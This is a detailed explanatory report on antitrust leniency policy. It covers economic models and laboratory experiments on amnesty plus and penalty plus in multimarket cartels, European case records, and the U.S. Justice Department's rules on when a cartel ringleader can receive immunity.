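Roux and von Ungern-Sternberg consider two firms that collude with each other in two markets, A and B. Each firm earns ΠA and ΠB from the cartels and nothing in a market where it competes. The fines are FA and FB. After the cartels have formed, a change such as customer complaints or a bigger enforcement budget raises the chance of detection, and the firms reconsider. The race to confess works as in the earlier example of two firms.

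Suppose investigators have exposed cartel A and would find cartel B with probability qB. A firm that stays silent about B earns the cartel profit ΠB if they miss it and pays the fine FB if they find it, so its expected payoff is (1 − qB)ΠB − qB·FB. A firm that confesses while its partner stays silent loses the profit but pays no fine, so its payoff is zero. Confessing is therefore worth more than silence once qB exceeds ΠB/(ΠB + FB).

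Amnesty plus adds a reward for confessing B, and Roux and von Ungern-Sternberg assume that it refunds the whole fine for A (FA). A firm that confesses alone is then FA better off, so it will stay silent only if silence is worth at least FA. Penalty plus raises the fine for B by a fraction α if the firm has already been convicted in A. The table gives the resulting thresholds, first in general and then for profits of 100 in each market, FA = 60, FB = 100 and α = 0.5.

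| Rule | Firms confess B if qB exceeds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency alone | ΠB / (ΠB + FB) | 100/200 = 0.50 |
| Amnesty plus | (ΠB − FA) / (ΠB + FB) | 40/200 = 0.20 |
| Amnesty plus and penalty plus | (ΠB − FA) / (ΠB + (1 + α)FB) | 40/250 = 0.16 |

Amnesty plus seems to account for nearly all of the drop in the threshold here, but only because of the full refund, which is far more than the Antitrust Division gives. Roux (2010), in *Leniency Programs, Antitrust Enforcement and Multimarket Contact*, reworked the model to allow for smaller discounts. With a realistic discount, the two rules matter about equally. If confessing B takes a quarter off the fine for A, or 15, amnesty plus lowers the threshold only to 85/200, or 0.425, and penalty plus then lowers it to 0.34.

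### Before either cartel comes to light

Some companies confess to one cartel but hide others. Rhône-Poulenc gave the authorities evidence about vitamins A and E but none about its part in the vitamin D3 cartel, and it went on colluding in methionine and methylglucamine. A partial confession still exposes at least one cartel. With the same profits and fines as before, amnesty plus can discourage companies from confessing even partially.

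Suppose that leniency applies alone, without penalty plus, and that investigators would find cartel A with probability 0.2 and cartel B with probability 0.6. Cartel A is worth keeping because 0.2 is below its threshold of 100/160, or 0.625. Cartel B has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, so each firm wants to get out of it. What happens in B does not affect A, so both firms rush to confess B and carry on with A.

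With amnesty plus, a confession in B puts A in danger. The firm that loses the race over B owes 100, and it can recover all of that by confessing A, which is worth at most 100 to it. The threshold for A falls from 0.625 to (100 − 100)/160, which is zero, so any chance of detection is enough to set off a second race. The firms can no longer confess B and keep A, so they must either confess both cartels or keep quiet about both.

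If they keep quiet, investigators find A with probability 0.2. Both firms then race to confess B. The winner gets immunity in B and its fine for A back, while the loser pays both fines, 160 in total, so each firm expects to lose 80. With probability 0.8, investigators miss A, which brings in 100, and B contributes its −20. Silence is therefore worth

0.2 × (−80) + 0.8 × (100 − 20) = −16 + 64 = 48.

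A firm that confesses both cartels while its partner stays silent ends up with zero, so it stays silent too. Amnesty plus therefore protects cartel B, which the firms would otherwise have confessed. It also leaves them richer than leniency alone, under which each could expect 68 from A but an average loss of 50 in the race to confess B, for a total of 18.

Other detection probabilities lead to other outcomes:

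| Chance of finding A | Chance of finding B | Confessed under leniency alone | Confessed with amnesty plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | Neither | Neither at first; B if investigators find A |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | B | Neither at first; B if investigators find A |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | B | Both |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | A | Both |

In the last two rows, the cartel the firms want to leave is too risky to keep for the sake of the other, so they give up both. When the chance of finding A is 0.2, this happens once the chance of finding B passes 0.9. When the chance of finding B is 0.6, it happens once the chance of finding A passes 0.5. Amnesty plus is therefore most likely to backfire where enforcement is strong enough to make one cartel not worth keeping on its own but too weak to make firms give up both.

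Adding penalty plus to the second row lowers the value of silence from 48 to 43, because the loser of a later race over B would pay 150 instead of 100. This drop is too small to change the decision. In general, penalty plus makes silence about both cartels less valuable at this stage, but it also creates more cases in which exposing one cartel would bring down the other, and in those cases firms may prefer to say nothing.

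The result in the second row depends heavily on the size of the discount. After B comes to light, a firm has a reason to confess A only if doing so cuts its fine for B by more than 68%. Crompton's 59% discount, only part of which was for confessing other cartels, would be too small. With a smaller discount, the firms would confess B and keep A, as they do under leniency alone. But the necessary discount shrinks as A becomes easier to find. If investigators would find A with probability 0.4, a discount above 36% is enough to keep the firms quiet about both cartels.

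The value of silence also depends on the order of events. In the model, investigators look at A first, and if they miss it they never return to it, even if they later find B. If the discovery of B could still set off a race over A, silence would be worth about 10 instead of 48, which is still better than confessing.

Finally, staying silent takes a good deal of trust between the firms. Roux and von Ungern-Sternberg assume that when silence and confession are both stable, the firms settle on the one that pays them more. In the example, a firm does better by staying silent only if it believes there is less than a three-in-eight chance that its partner will confess both cartels. Researchers have since studied such choices in laboratory experiments.

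Roux concludes that a generous discount should be paired with a high probability of detection. A larger discount makes firms more willing to confess a second cartel after the first is discovered, but it also lowers their penalty if they wait until then. She also reports an objection from the competition-law scholar Wouter Wils, who argues that amnesty plus gives a company more than 100% leniency and that such a reward should be less necessary after a first conviction, when the risk of detection is already higher than usual.

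### Whether a second cartel forms at all

Roux and von Ungern-Sternberg assume that both cartels already exist. Lefouili and Roux (2012), in *Leniency programs for multimarket firms*, ask whether amnesty plus affects the decision to form them. They find two opposite effects that both grow with the discount. Firms may find it easier to sustain several cartels if they plan to confess to one after investigators find another. But a stronger incentive to confess can also make cartels end sooner or form later. An earlier version, a chapter of Roux's thesis, gives the conditions under which each effect is stronger.

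In that version, two firms sell in the same two markets year after year. A firm can cheat at any time by undercutting its partner and confessing. Undercutting doubles its profit for a year, and it avoids a fine by confessing. Collusion then ends for good. A cartel survives only if continuing is worth at least as much as cheating.

Suppose a large cartel earns each firm 100 a year and carries a fine of 300, and a small one earns 10 a year and carries a fine of 40. Investigators find each with probability *q* = 10% a year, and the firms value next year's money at *δ* = 72.5% of this year's. A cartel with profit *π* and fine *F* is then worth (*π* − *qF*)/(1 − *δ*(1 − *q*)). The large cartel is worth 70/0.3475, or about 201, and cheating on it pays 200, so the firms stick to it. The small one is worth about 17 and cheating on it pays 20, so it would collapse on its own.

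The firms can try to hold the small cartel together by threatening to end both cartels if anyone cheats in either. But the small cartel then lasts only until investigators find one of the two, because finding the small cartel ends it and finding the other removes the threat. The small cartel is therefore worth about 14.5. The two cartels together are worth 216, while cheating on both pays 220, so the small cartel still doesn't form.

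Amnesty plus now adds a discount of one third, or 100, off the fine for the large cartel. In 9% of years (0.1 × 0.9), investigators find only the large cartel. The small cartel is about to end anyway, so both firms race to confess to it. The winner saves 100 and the loser pays 40, an average gain of 30 each. Over the expected life of the arrangement, this adds about 6.5 to the value of the pair, raising it to 222.5. The small cartel forms because this is more than a firm would gain by cheating.

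The gain in that race is half the difference between the discount on the first fine and the fine for the second cartel. If the discount is no larger than the second fine, the race brings the firms no gain on average, and amnesty plus cannot encourage the small cartel. Roux therefore recommends that authorities never let the discount in one market exceed the fine that the confessing company avoids in the other.

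A modest discount can even prevent the small cartel. If the firms value next year's money at 73.5% of this year's, the pair of cartels is worth 221.6 without amnesty plus, just enough for both to survive. A discount of 20 instead of 100 still makes each firm want to confess the small cartel before the other does, but now the race costs them 10 each on average. The pair's value falls to 219.4, and the small cartel doesn't form. Amnesty plus can therefore deter a second cartel even if investigators could never find it themselves, as long as they might find the first and the discount is worth more than the second cartel's future profits.

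XYZ's discount of $4.8 million is well within Roux's rule, since its fine for sprockets would be at least $24 million. The Division's practice of giving smaller discounts for less significant cartels is also consistent with the rule, though it has no explicit cap. Brazil's flat reduction of one third would break the rule whenever the first fine is more than three times the second. Roux suggests that an authority that wants to look successful might be too generous with discounts for confessions, because outsiders can count the cartels it convicts but not the ones it deters.

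The rule is strictest when only two firms belong to both cartels. If five firms do, only one can win the discount and the other four pay the second fine, so the race is profitable on average only if the discount exceeds four times that fine. The harder case is when only one firm belongs to both cartels, as may be true of XYZ if no other widget maker sells sprockets. That firm has no rival for the discount, so any discount makes the second cartel more attractive to it.

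Marshall and colleagues examine how this affects the main cartel. Two firms collude in a main product, and each can also form a minor cartel with another partner. The minor cartel is a sacrificial cartel, which a firm forms or confesses in order to protect a more valuable one. A firm that loses the race to confess in the main product can still get a discount by confessing the minor cartel.

The example of firms A and B from the start of the report illustrates how much this could matter. With a 10% chance of detection, A confessed if it thought there was more than a one-in-six chance that B would. Suppose each firm also has a minor cartel it can report if needed, which would take 40 off its fine. Joint silence is now worth 14 instead of 10, and a firm whose partner confesses first pays 60 instead of 100. A therefore stays silent until it puts the chance of B confessing at almost one in three.

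That calculation leaves out what the minor cartel costs to run, and 40% is a large discount for confessing something trivial. Marshall and colleagues point out that ordinary discounts for companies that come second have the same drawback, since they also make losing the race to confess less painful. The drawback is therefore not an argument against amnesty plus in particular, but it does suggest that the more an authority offers latecomers of any sort, the less firms need to fear that another will confess first.

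### Declaring a second cartel before anyone investigates it

The models above concentrate on the discount. A newly convicted company must also tell prosecutors whether it is colluding in any other product, and the timing of its answer can matter as much as the discount. Roux describes a similar "omnibus question" that companies' representatives must answer when they enter the leniency program. If the answer is false, the company loses its immunity.

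Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall (2015) modeled this question in *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders*. Defense lawyers they interviewed estimated that 80% to 90% of American leniency applications come after an investigation has opened. Companies usually wait until they see a threat, but in the model a convicted company must say whether it colludes in a second product before it knows whether investigators have any evidence there. If it denies colluding, it can never apply for leniency in that product. Marx and colleagues call this "penalty-plus leniency", but "declaration rule" is a clearer name because their model leaves out the heavier fine.

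Suppose each of two firms earns 100 from the second cartel, the fine is 200 and a firm with immunity pays nothing. Each firm's lawyers have a 40% chance of finding enough evidence to support an application. They may fail because managers won't talk or the evidence is kept elsewhere. In the organic peroxides cartel, for example, the consulting firm AC Treuhand kept the market-share agreements in Switzerland, on pink and red paper that members could not take away.

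Let *p* be the chance that prosecutors win a case without anyone's confession. A firm with evidence in hand compares two possibilities.

- The partner will confess if it also has evidence. If the firm confesses, it loses the race 20% of the time (half of 40%) and expects to lose 40. If it stays silent, it pays 200 with probability 0.4, and otherwise it expects 100 − 300*p*.
- The partner will stay silent. The firm gets zero if it confesses and expects 100 − 300*p* if it doesn't.

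For middling values of *p*, each firm would do what it expects the other to do, so the model needs a further assumption to predict whether they confess. Marx and colleagues assume that each firm estimates *p* with a tiny private error. A firm right at the tipping point then thinks its partner's estimate is equally likely to be slightly higher, in which case the partner confesses, or slightly lower, in which case it stays silent. With those odds, confession is worth −20 on average and silence is worth 40 − 240*p*, so the firm confesses if *p* is above 0.25.

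Under ordinary leniency, the firm makes this choice after an investigation has opened. If prosecutors would then win 90% of the time, *p* is 0.9 and the firm confesses. Under the declaration rule, the firm must choose before an investigation opens. If the chance of an investigation is 20%, *p* is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the firm denies everything. It would do so even if every investigation ended in a conviction, because *p* would still be only 0.2.

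This is the condition under which firms never confess the second product: the chance that investigators will open a case there must be below the cutoff for confessing. If *f* is the fine and *ℓ* is what a successful confessor still has to pay, both as multiples of the cartel profit, and *ρ* is the chance that a firm's lawyers find evidence, the cutoff is

1 − (4 − *ρ*)(*f* − *ℓ*) / (2(2 − *ρ*)(1 + *f*)).

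Marx and colleagues also require *ρ* to be less than 2(1 + *ℓ*)/(2 + *f* + *ℓ*), which is 0.5 in the example. This ensures that some cases are weak enough for silence to be the only sensible choice. Their argument for a single outcome starts from those cases and extends to the others.

The result also requires that lying adds little to the fine. Marx and colleagues say that a small increase for firms that denied a second cartel would not change the result. An unlimited increase would, but they think sentencing guidelines rule it out. In the example, doubling the fine would be enough. If a firm that denied the cartel paid 400 instead of 200, the cutoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.05. With a 20% chance of an investigation, the firm would then confess whenever prosecutors had better than a one-in-four chance of winning the resulting case. In the earlier example, XYZ knew about the sprockets cartel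 and kept quiet, and penalty plus doubled its fine, so the actual rule might well prevent the silence that the model predicts.

The ban on later applications is just as important. Marx and colleagues note that if firms could still apply after an investigation had opened, the declaration rule would have the same effect as ordinary leniency. American practice has probably moved closer to the model since 2015, because a company that knowingly denied a cartel would struggle to meet the newer requirement to report promptly.

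Individuals who deny a cartel also run risks that the model leaves out. *Antitrust Leniency with Multi-Product Colluders* (Marshall, Marx and Mezzetti, 2013), an early draft of the same work, describes Kuno Sommer, one of the Roche executives who denied the vitamin cartels during the citric acid case. Sommer later served four months in an American prison and paid a $100,000 fine for price fixing and for making false statements.

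### Getting convicted on purpose

If the declaration rule leads firms to keep silent about a second product, a conviction in the first can help them protect the cartel in the second. Each firm would like to promise its partner that it will never confess that valuable cartel, but under ordinary leniency the promise is not credible, because both firms start to worry once an investigation opens. After a conviction in the first product, both have to deny the second cartel before any investigation of it, and neither can confess it afterwards, so the promise becomes credible.

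Under the declaration rule, firms with a valuable cartel might start a second, "sacrificial" cartel in a minor product, confess it or let investigators find it, and accept a small fine for the sake of the protection. Marx and colleagues compare this to a gang that makes new members commit a crime so that defecting becomes riskier for them. Greece once offered similar protection by accident when it barred firms with a previous cartel conviction from leniency. Marx and colleagues suggest that firms could also exploit a ban on leniency for ringleaders.

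The protection's value depends on how strong a case investigators would typically have. The table keeps the numbers from the previous example, with a 20% chance of an investigation whether or not the firms already have a conviction. It compares two situations, one where prosecutors' chance of winning without a confession could be anything from 0 to 100% and one where it is always close to 30%.

| | Any chance from 0 to 100% equally likely | Chance always close to 30% |
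|---|---|---|
| Risk of conviction in the valuable product, no earlier conviction | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| Same risk after a conviction in the minor product | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Gain to each firm, if the valuable cartel earns it 100 | 1.2 | 14.1 |

In the first situation, the firms gain little by sacrificing a minor cartel. The valuable cartel is safer, but most of that benefit is cancelled because the firm that would have won the race to confess no longer gets immunity. A minor cartel would be worthwhile only if it cost each firm less than 1.2. In the second situation, prosecutors have weak cases and depend on the race to win them. Without the race, the risk of conviction falls by more than half, and the firms could afford to spend up to 14 on a minor cartel they intend to sacrifice.

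The protection also has to be worth the trouble of setting up the minor cartel, and firms have to plan for a conviction they could have avoided altogether. Marx and colleagues prove that firms can have an incentive to form sacrificial cartels, but they do not identify a company that has done so.

### Investigating a convicted firm's other products

An authority can reduce the value of a sacrificial cartel by looking more closely at the other products a convicted firm sells. This is called cartel profiling, and the Antitrust Division does it openly. Hammond said in 2004 that the Division would focus on industries adjacent to those with known cartels and on companies that had belonged to other cartels.

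A little profiling may be enough to remove the firms' gain. In the first column of the table, the gain disappears if a conviction in the minor product raises the chance of an investigation in the valuable one from 20% to 20.8%. In the second column, the chance has to rise to about 36%. So profiling does the most good where prosecutors could win without a confession, and it takes more effort where they rely on one.

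But profiling also makes firms less willing to confess the first cartel, because a confession now makes an investigation of the second more likely. Suppose the valuable cartel earns five times as much as the minor one, and prosecutors' chances of winning are again spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Under the declaration rule without profiling, firms under investigation in the minor product confess if they think prosecutors have more than a 23% chance of winning without a confession. If profiling means that a conviction in the minor product raises the chance of an investigation in the valuable one from 20% to 24%, that threshold rises to 31%.

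The overall risk of conviction then falls from 13.7% to 13.1% in the minor product and rises from 13.1% to 13.4% in the valuable one. Profiling would therefore lead to fewer convictions in total, but it would probably still protect customers better, because the cartel earns five times as much in the valuable product.

The trade-off also exists under ordinary leniency, without the declaration rule, and Roux finds much the same with amnesty plus. Investigations that roll over from one market to the next make firms more willing to confess the second cartel once the first has been exposed. But where amnesty plus already discourages firms from confessing the first cartel, such investigations extend that effect to a wider range of cases.

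The order in which an authority takes up its cases therefore matters. Without profiling, the declaration rule gives the authority a reason to pursue the more profitable cartel first, because confessions are most likely there and the rule then protects only the less profitable one. Firms would prefer the opposite order and may reveal a minor cartel early to bring it about. If the authority reliably follows up on convictions, starting with the less profitable cartel becomes more attractive to it, because a conviction there leads investigators to the more profitable one.

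## What experiments and case records show about amnesty plus

In the models, amnesty plus can expose a second cartel or help firms sustain two, depending on the fine, the discount and how much the firms trust each other. Case records are a poor test of which happens more often, because they omit cartels that investigators missed. In laboratory experiments, researchers can observe all the cartels, including those nobody reports.

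### Two markets in a laboratory

In *Fighting Multi-Market Cartels* (2019), Brisset, Cochard and Lambert used an experiment to compare amnesty plus with the European rule, which offers leniency without the extra discount. The French conference version, *Lutte contre les cartels multi-marchés*, describes the experiment in detail. The subjects were 128 students in Strasbourg. Each played a firm that competed with one other student's firm in two markets. They earned €27.10 on average.

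In every period, a pair of firms could form a cartel in one market, both or neither. They had 20 seconds to exchange price proposals by computer. A firm earned 100 points per market at the competitive price and 180 at the best cartel price, but it could earn 296 once by undercutting a partner that kept to the agreed price. After setting prices, each firm could report any cartel it belonged to. The authority then found each unreported cartel with a probability of 10% and fined both members 186 points. If it found one cartel, the chance of finding the other rose to 26%. After each period, the match had an 85% chance of continuing.

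The two rules differ only when the authority has just found one cartel and the other is still hidden. The table shows how many points a firm then gains or loses by reporting the hidden cartel.

| | Leniency alone | Amnesty plus |
|---|---|---|
| Only this firm reports | 0 | +186 |
| Both firms report | −93 | 0 |
| Only the partner reports | −186 | −186 |

The extra 186 is a full refund of the first fine, as in Roux and von Ungern-Sternberg's model, so the experiment tests a very generous version of amnesty plus.

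Brisset and colleagues assigned 32 subjects to each of four treatments. Two treatments, one for each rule, covered the whole game. The other two began just after the authority had found one of two cartels, because this situation rarely arose in the full game.

| Share of subjects' decisions | Leniency alone | Amnesty plus |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted a cartel in both markets at the start of a match | 53.8% | 51.6% |
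| Broke the agreed price | 26.6% | 41.4% |
| Reported after breaking the agreed price | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| Reported a cartel before the authority's check, whether or not they had cheated | 26.5% | 45.3% |
| Reported the second cartel after the authority found the first | 20.6% | 45.3% |

The strongest result is in the last row, which comes from the two shorter treatments. Amnesty plus more than doubled reports of the second cartel, a difference significant at the 1% level. The rise in reporting after cheating is significant at the 5% level, but the differences in cheating and in overall early reporting are significant only at the 10% level. Each comparison uses only eight separate groups of subjects.

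The increase in early reporting is surprising, because a report made before the authority finds anything earns the same with or without amnesty plus. Brisset and colleagues suggest that subjects under amnesty plus thought their partner was more likely to report. If so, amnesty plus weakens cartels partly by making members distrust each other before anyone can claim the discount. Subjects also cheated and reported more as they met new partners, although they remained just as willing to form cartels.

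Still, fewer than half of the subjects reported the other cartel once the authority had found one. The model predicts that a firm that cares only about its earnings would report it under either rule.

The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether amnesty plus encourages cartels. Brisset and colleagues chose the numbers so that, in theory, firms could sustain two cartels under amnesty plus but only one under leniency alone. They found no significant difference in the number of cartels that subjects wanted. But under amnesty plus, keeping to both cartels was worth 1,728 points to a firm over the expected length of a match, and cheating on both was worth 1,725. The 3-point difference was less than two euro cents, which hardly any student would have noticed. The estimate is also imprecise. A rough calculation from the reported standard errors suggests that the data are compatible with a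 rise of 20 percentage points in the share of subjects who wanted two cartels.

### What the size of the fine changes

Four years later, the same researchers tested different fines and added a policy without leniency in *Is Amnesty Plus More Successful in Fighting Multimarket Cartels?* (2023). According to the *General Instructions* for subjects, a firm that reports a cartel under this policy pays the full fine, as does its partner. A firm can therefore report a cartel to punish a partner who cheated, but not to reduce its own fine.

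Amnesty plus significantly increased the number of multimarket cartels and led to higher prices when the fine was low. When the fine was high, it had the same effect on collusion as the other two policies and produced more reports than ordinary leniency, both before any investigation and after a first conviction. The 2019 experiment, which used a single fine of 186, had also found more reporting and no clear change in cartels. Amnesty plus made single-market cartels less stable than ordinary leniency did.

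The formulas from the 2019 experiment help explain why the size of the fine matters. A firm that undercuts its partner in both markets and reports both cartels pays no fine, so cheating is worth 1,725 points however high the fine is. Staying loyal is worth less as the fine rises, because the authority may find the cartels. The table applies the formulas to two other fines, chosen for illustration.

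| Fine | Two cartels under leniency alone | Two cartels under amnesty plus | Cheating on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,754 | 1,783 | 1,725 |
| 186 | 1,674 | 1,728 | 1,725 |
| 250 | 1,614 | 1,686 | 1,725 |

With a fine of 250, firms should cheat under both rules, so the refund cannot sustain the second cartel. With fines between about 131 and 189, two cartels survive only under amnesty plus. With fines below about 131, they survive under either rule, but amnesty plus makes them more profitable. This result matches the 2023 experiment's finding that a high enough fine removes the danger of amnesty plus encouraging cartels.

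Distrust probably contributes too. In *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2014) found that under leniency a high fine deters cartels even if the authority has no chance of finding them by itself. This appears to be mainly because cartel members fear that a partner will cheat and report. A low fine makes a partner's report less frightening, while amnesty plus still offers a refund if the authority finds one of the cartels. In the same study, subjects without leniency used low fines to punish partners who cheated, which can help keep a cartel together.

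A higher fine did not lower prices in the 2023 experiment. Under ordinary leniency and without leniency, prices rose with the fine but did not exceed those under amnesty plus. This may be because a high fine deters wary pairs from colluding, leaving cartels whose members trust each other enough to charge more.

The 2023 result also complicates Roux's advice that the discount should never exceed the fine a firm avoids by confessing the second cartel. The two amounts were equal in the experiment, yet amnesty plus increased multimarket cartels when the fine was low. In Roux's example, without amnesty plus, the second cartel would have ended with no race to confess. In the experiment, the second cartel could still be fined, so firms had reason to race under ordinary leniency too, which would cost each firm half the fine on average. Amnesty plus refunds that cost, so a discount within Roux's limit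 can still make a pair of cartels more attractive.

### Trust and civil damages

The subjects in these experiments could exchange only prices, whereas members of a real cartel may have known each other for years. *Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence* (Brisset and Peterlé, 2025) notes that leniency deterred cartels no better than ordinary enforcement in recent experiments where subjects could talk freely. Conversation lets partners build trust, which may weaken the suspicion that seems to drive early reporting under amnesty plus.

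Real firms also face damages claims from their customers. Brisset and Peterlé tested the effect of such claims in a single market, without amnesty plus, and let subjects chat freely. When there were no damages, subjects reported in 30% of the decisions where they could, and in 50% once the authority had announced an investigation. When both firms had to pay their share of the damages even if they reported, these figures fell to 11% and 24%. The overall drop was significant in regressions but not in simpler tests. Cartels also became more common with damages, contrary to the model's prediction.

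American immunity does not remove such claims either, so a company considering amnesty plus may be less willing to report than the Strasbourg students were. But a confession can also keep its executives out of prison, and no student faced that risk. The experiments are more useful for comparing the rules than for predicting how often companies will confess.

### Investigations that led to other markets

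In 2006, about half of American international cartel investigations had begun with evidence from another market. The share was already nearly as high in January 2005, when the U.S. Department of Justice had about 50 grand juries investigating international cartels. The department cited this share in its account of amnesty plus but did not say how many of the investigations came from companies that used the rule.

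Seized emails or a witness can also lead an investigation to another market without amnesty plus. The company with immunity in widgets may also report a sprockets cartel, but it has no widgets fine for amnesty plus to reduce. The department's figure shows that one cartel case often leads to another, but amnesty plus could account for most of those new cases or only a few.

A count of companies that received the discount would overstate its effect, because some would have confessed for immunity alone. In the 2019 experiment, subjects reported the second cartel 20.6% of the time without the discount and 45.3% with it. If companies behaved similarly, about 45% of the confessions made under amnesty plus would have happened without the discount.

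Figures for all leniency applications are even weaker evidence about amnesty plus. The Justice Department received about one application a year before it revised its program in 1993, and about two a month by 2005. But the 1993 revision made immunity easier to get, and amnesty plus began six years later, so amnesty plus alone cannot explain the increase. The more recent decline that Parker Poe reported doesn't show that amnesty plus has stopped working, either.

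### Firms that colluded in several products

European records are more informative about individual companies than American ones, because the Commission's decisions name the companies that received leniency. The Justice Department keeps its applicants confidential, although some become known in other ways. Marx and colleagues examined the European decisions from 2001 to 2012, which covered cartels in 101 products. One firm escaped its fine entirely through leniency in 55 of these products, and at least one firm received some reduction in 87.

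Their tables and notes identify 74 firms that colluded in more than one product. Of these, 21 received full immunity in at least one product. The other 53 never received it, including 15 that colluded in three or more products and 38 that colluded in exactly two. The table shows how three of the most frequent offenders fared.

| Firm | Products with collusion | Full immunity | Partial reduction | No reduction |
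|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roche | 13 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| BASF | 11 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Akzo Nobel | 9 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Akzo Nobel, a Dutch chemical company, received full immunity for a third of its products, even though Europe offered no discount on its other fines in return. Like Interbrew's confession over Luxembourg beer, this suggests that immunity alone can sometimes be enough to make a firm confess. Roche and the German chemical company BASF never received full immunity, but each got a smaller reduction for nine products. They may have been ineligible in some cases rather than too late, because until 2002 the European rules denied full immunity to firms that had instigated a cartel or played a determining role in it.

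These figures cannot show how often a convicted firm has another, separate cartel. Marx and colleagues caution that cartels in several products may really be parts of one larger conspiracy. A case like vitamins, where one decision covered many products, can make the same few firms look like habitual offenders. Cartel profiling may also make multiproduct collusion appear more common among detected cartels than among cartels in general. But firms that hide a second cartel are recorded as having only one, which biases the figures the other way.

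European cases also can't show what would have happened without amnesty plus, because the American rule may have contributed to some European confessions. Marx and colleagues cite a 2007 estimate that nearly half of European cases since 2000 involved an earlier or simultaneous application for immunity in the United States. A company that confessed to a second cartel there to earn the American discount would have had good reason to apply in Europe too, before the European Commission learned of the case.

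Better records of confessions would still leave out the cartels that nobody found, so they couldn't show whether amnesty plus exposes a larger share of cartels. Suppose there are 100 hidden second cartels and the authorities expose 20 of them. After they introduce amnesty plus, they expose 30. If there are still 100 such cartels, the rule has raised the exposure rate from 20% to 30%, and 70 remain hidden. But if the discount has encouraged firms to form 50 more, the rate is still 20% and 120 remain hidden.

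## Who counts as a ringleader under leniency rules

Amnesty plus helps companies that came too late for immunity, but a ringleader can be refused immunity even if it comes first and has the best evidence. American prosecutors can refuse on either of two grounds: the company coerced another party into the cartel, or it was the cartel's leader or originator. Of these grounds, only coercion applies in the European Union today. In the United States, a company can fail on the second ground without having threatened anyone.

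The condition applies to each cartel separately. If XYZ ran the widget cartel but only took part in the sprocket cartel, it can still get immunity for sprockets and therefore a smaller fine for widgets. It can get neither if it ran the sprocket cartel. This follows from the principle that a company must meet every condition for the particular offense it reports, which Spratling set out in *The Corporate Leniency Policy* (1998), a speech he gave the year before he announced amnesty plus. With the figures used earlier, being the ringleader in sprockets would cost XYZ about $21.6 million, made up of a $16.8 million fine for sprockets, after the ordinary discount for cooperation, and the loss of the $4.8 million discount on widgets.

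### The 1993 wording

The Division's August 1993 policy, attached to the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Chief Announces Two Policy Changes* (1993), treated ringleaders differently depending on when they came forward. A company that applied before an investigation began, under what is now Type A, could qualify only if it had not coerced another party to participate and "clearly was not the leader in, or originator of, the activity".

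The alternative route, now called Type B, used to treat the applicant's role as only one factor in deciding whether immunity would be unfair to others. The Division gave most weight to how early the company had come forward and whether it had coerced anyone or clearly been the leader or originator. The company's burden was low before an investigation began and rose as the Division came closer to having enough evidence to convict. A leader that failed the Type A test therefore still had some chance under Type B if it came forward early. Type B now includes the ringleader condition too, so on paper such a leader no longer has that chance.

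A doubtful case would count against a Type A applicant, which had to be clearly *not* the leader, but in favor of a Type B applicant, for which the question was whether it clearly *was* the leader. In practice, the Division has given Type A applicants the benefit of the doubt too. By the time of the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Antitrust Division's Leniency Program* (2017), a company lost immunity on this ground only if it was "clearly the single organizer or single ringleader".

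In the model leniency letter of that period, however, the applicant stated that it had not coerced anyone and was not the leader or originator, and it accepted the burden of proving this. Proof could be hard to find if the secret agreement had begun a decade earlier among executives who had since left. The Division's generous reading therefore matters more to applicants than it would if prosecutors had to prove leadership.

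### Why joint leaders stay eligible

Spratling based the narrow reading on the policy's wording, which refers to "the" leader and "the" originator, not "a" leader or "an" originator. He concluded that where the members were equals, or where two or more of them led, any of them would meet this part of the test under Type A and might do so under Type B.

The 2017 FAQ kept this interpretation and added two examples. If a five-firm cartel has two ringleaders, all five firms can potentially get immunity. If a cartel has only two members and each played a decisive role in running it, either can apply. The Department of Justice also said that a company does not become the leader just by being the largest in its industry or having the greatest market share.

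Suppose firm A calls the meetings, sets the prices and keeps the records for a cartel of five. A is the single organizer, so it cannot get immunity. If firm B had done half of this work, both A and B would be eligible, even though the cartel would have been just as harmful and A might have been just as guilty. The rule excludes a member only if its role stands apart from all the others, so the member most to blame may still be eligible.

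The policy's wording doesn't protect joint coercers as it does joint leaders. It excludes an applicant that coerced another party, and doesn't require that the applicant acted alone. If A and B together threaten to drive C out of business unless it joins the cartel, neither should qualify for leniency, even though jointly leading the cartel would not have disqualified them.

### The "driving force" test since 2022

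In April 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice announced a revised leniency policy and a much longer FAQ. According to *DOJ Antitrust Division Updates Leniency Policy* (2022), by the law firm Clifford Chance, the Division now looks at all the circumstances and asks whether the applicant is "uniquely situated" among the members and "appears to be the driving force behind the cartel". A company can be a ringleader because of its economic power or influence relative to the others.

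Size alone still does not make a company a ringleader, and neither does making the first invitation to take part. This second limit leaves the word "originator" with little effect of its own. A company that suggested the cartel at a trade fair and then became one member among several originated it in the ordinary sense, but it can still get immunity. The Division would need something more to refuse it, such as continuing control over the others.

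The current FAQ keeps the example of two firms with decisive roles, both of which remain eligible, and contrasts it with a dominant bidder that extracts agreements from small rivals. Suppose one company wins 80% of a city's road-paving contracts and three small companies share the rest. The large company visits each small one, gets it to promise not to bid for the biggest jobs, and decides which small jobs it may have in return. The small companies lack comparable power and may never have spoken to one another. The 80% share matters because the large company used its position to build and run the cartel. If two companies with 40% each had made the same visits together, neither would be uniquely situated.

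Clifford Chance welcomed the definition as "a bit of good news" in an update that it otherwise thought likely to discourage applicants. The old wording had worried its lawyers because it can be hard to tell leaders from followers in a cartel of competitors. But the new wording leaves more to prosecutors' judgment. In 2017 a company had to be clearly the single ringleader, whereas now it only has to appear, in all the circumstances, to be the driving force. A company that merely proposed the cartel has more certainty than before, but one with great influence over its partners may have less.

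Both versions of the FAQ describe exclusion on this ground as rare. In *Antitrust Division Updates*, Price and Burnham (2022) wrote that the Division generally interprets the policy in the applicant's favor. They were then the Division's director of criminal enforcement and an assistant chief in one of its criminal sections. The Division had issued more than 570 markers and later prosecuted only one applicant, which had continued its crime after claiming to have stopped.

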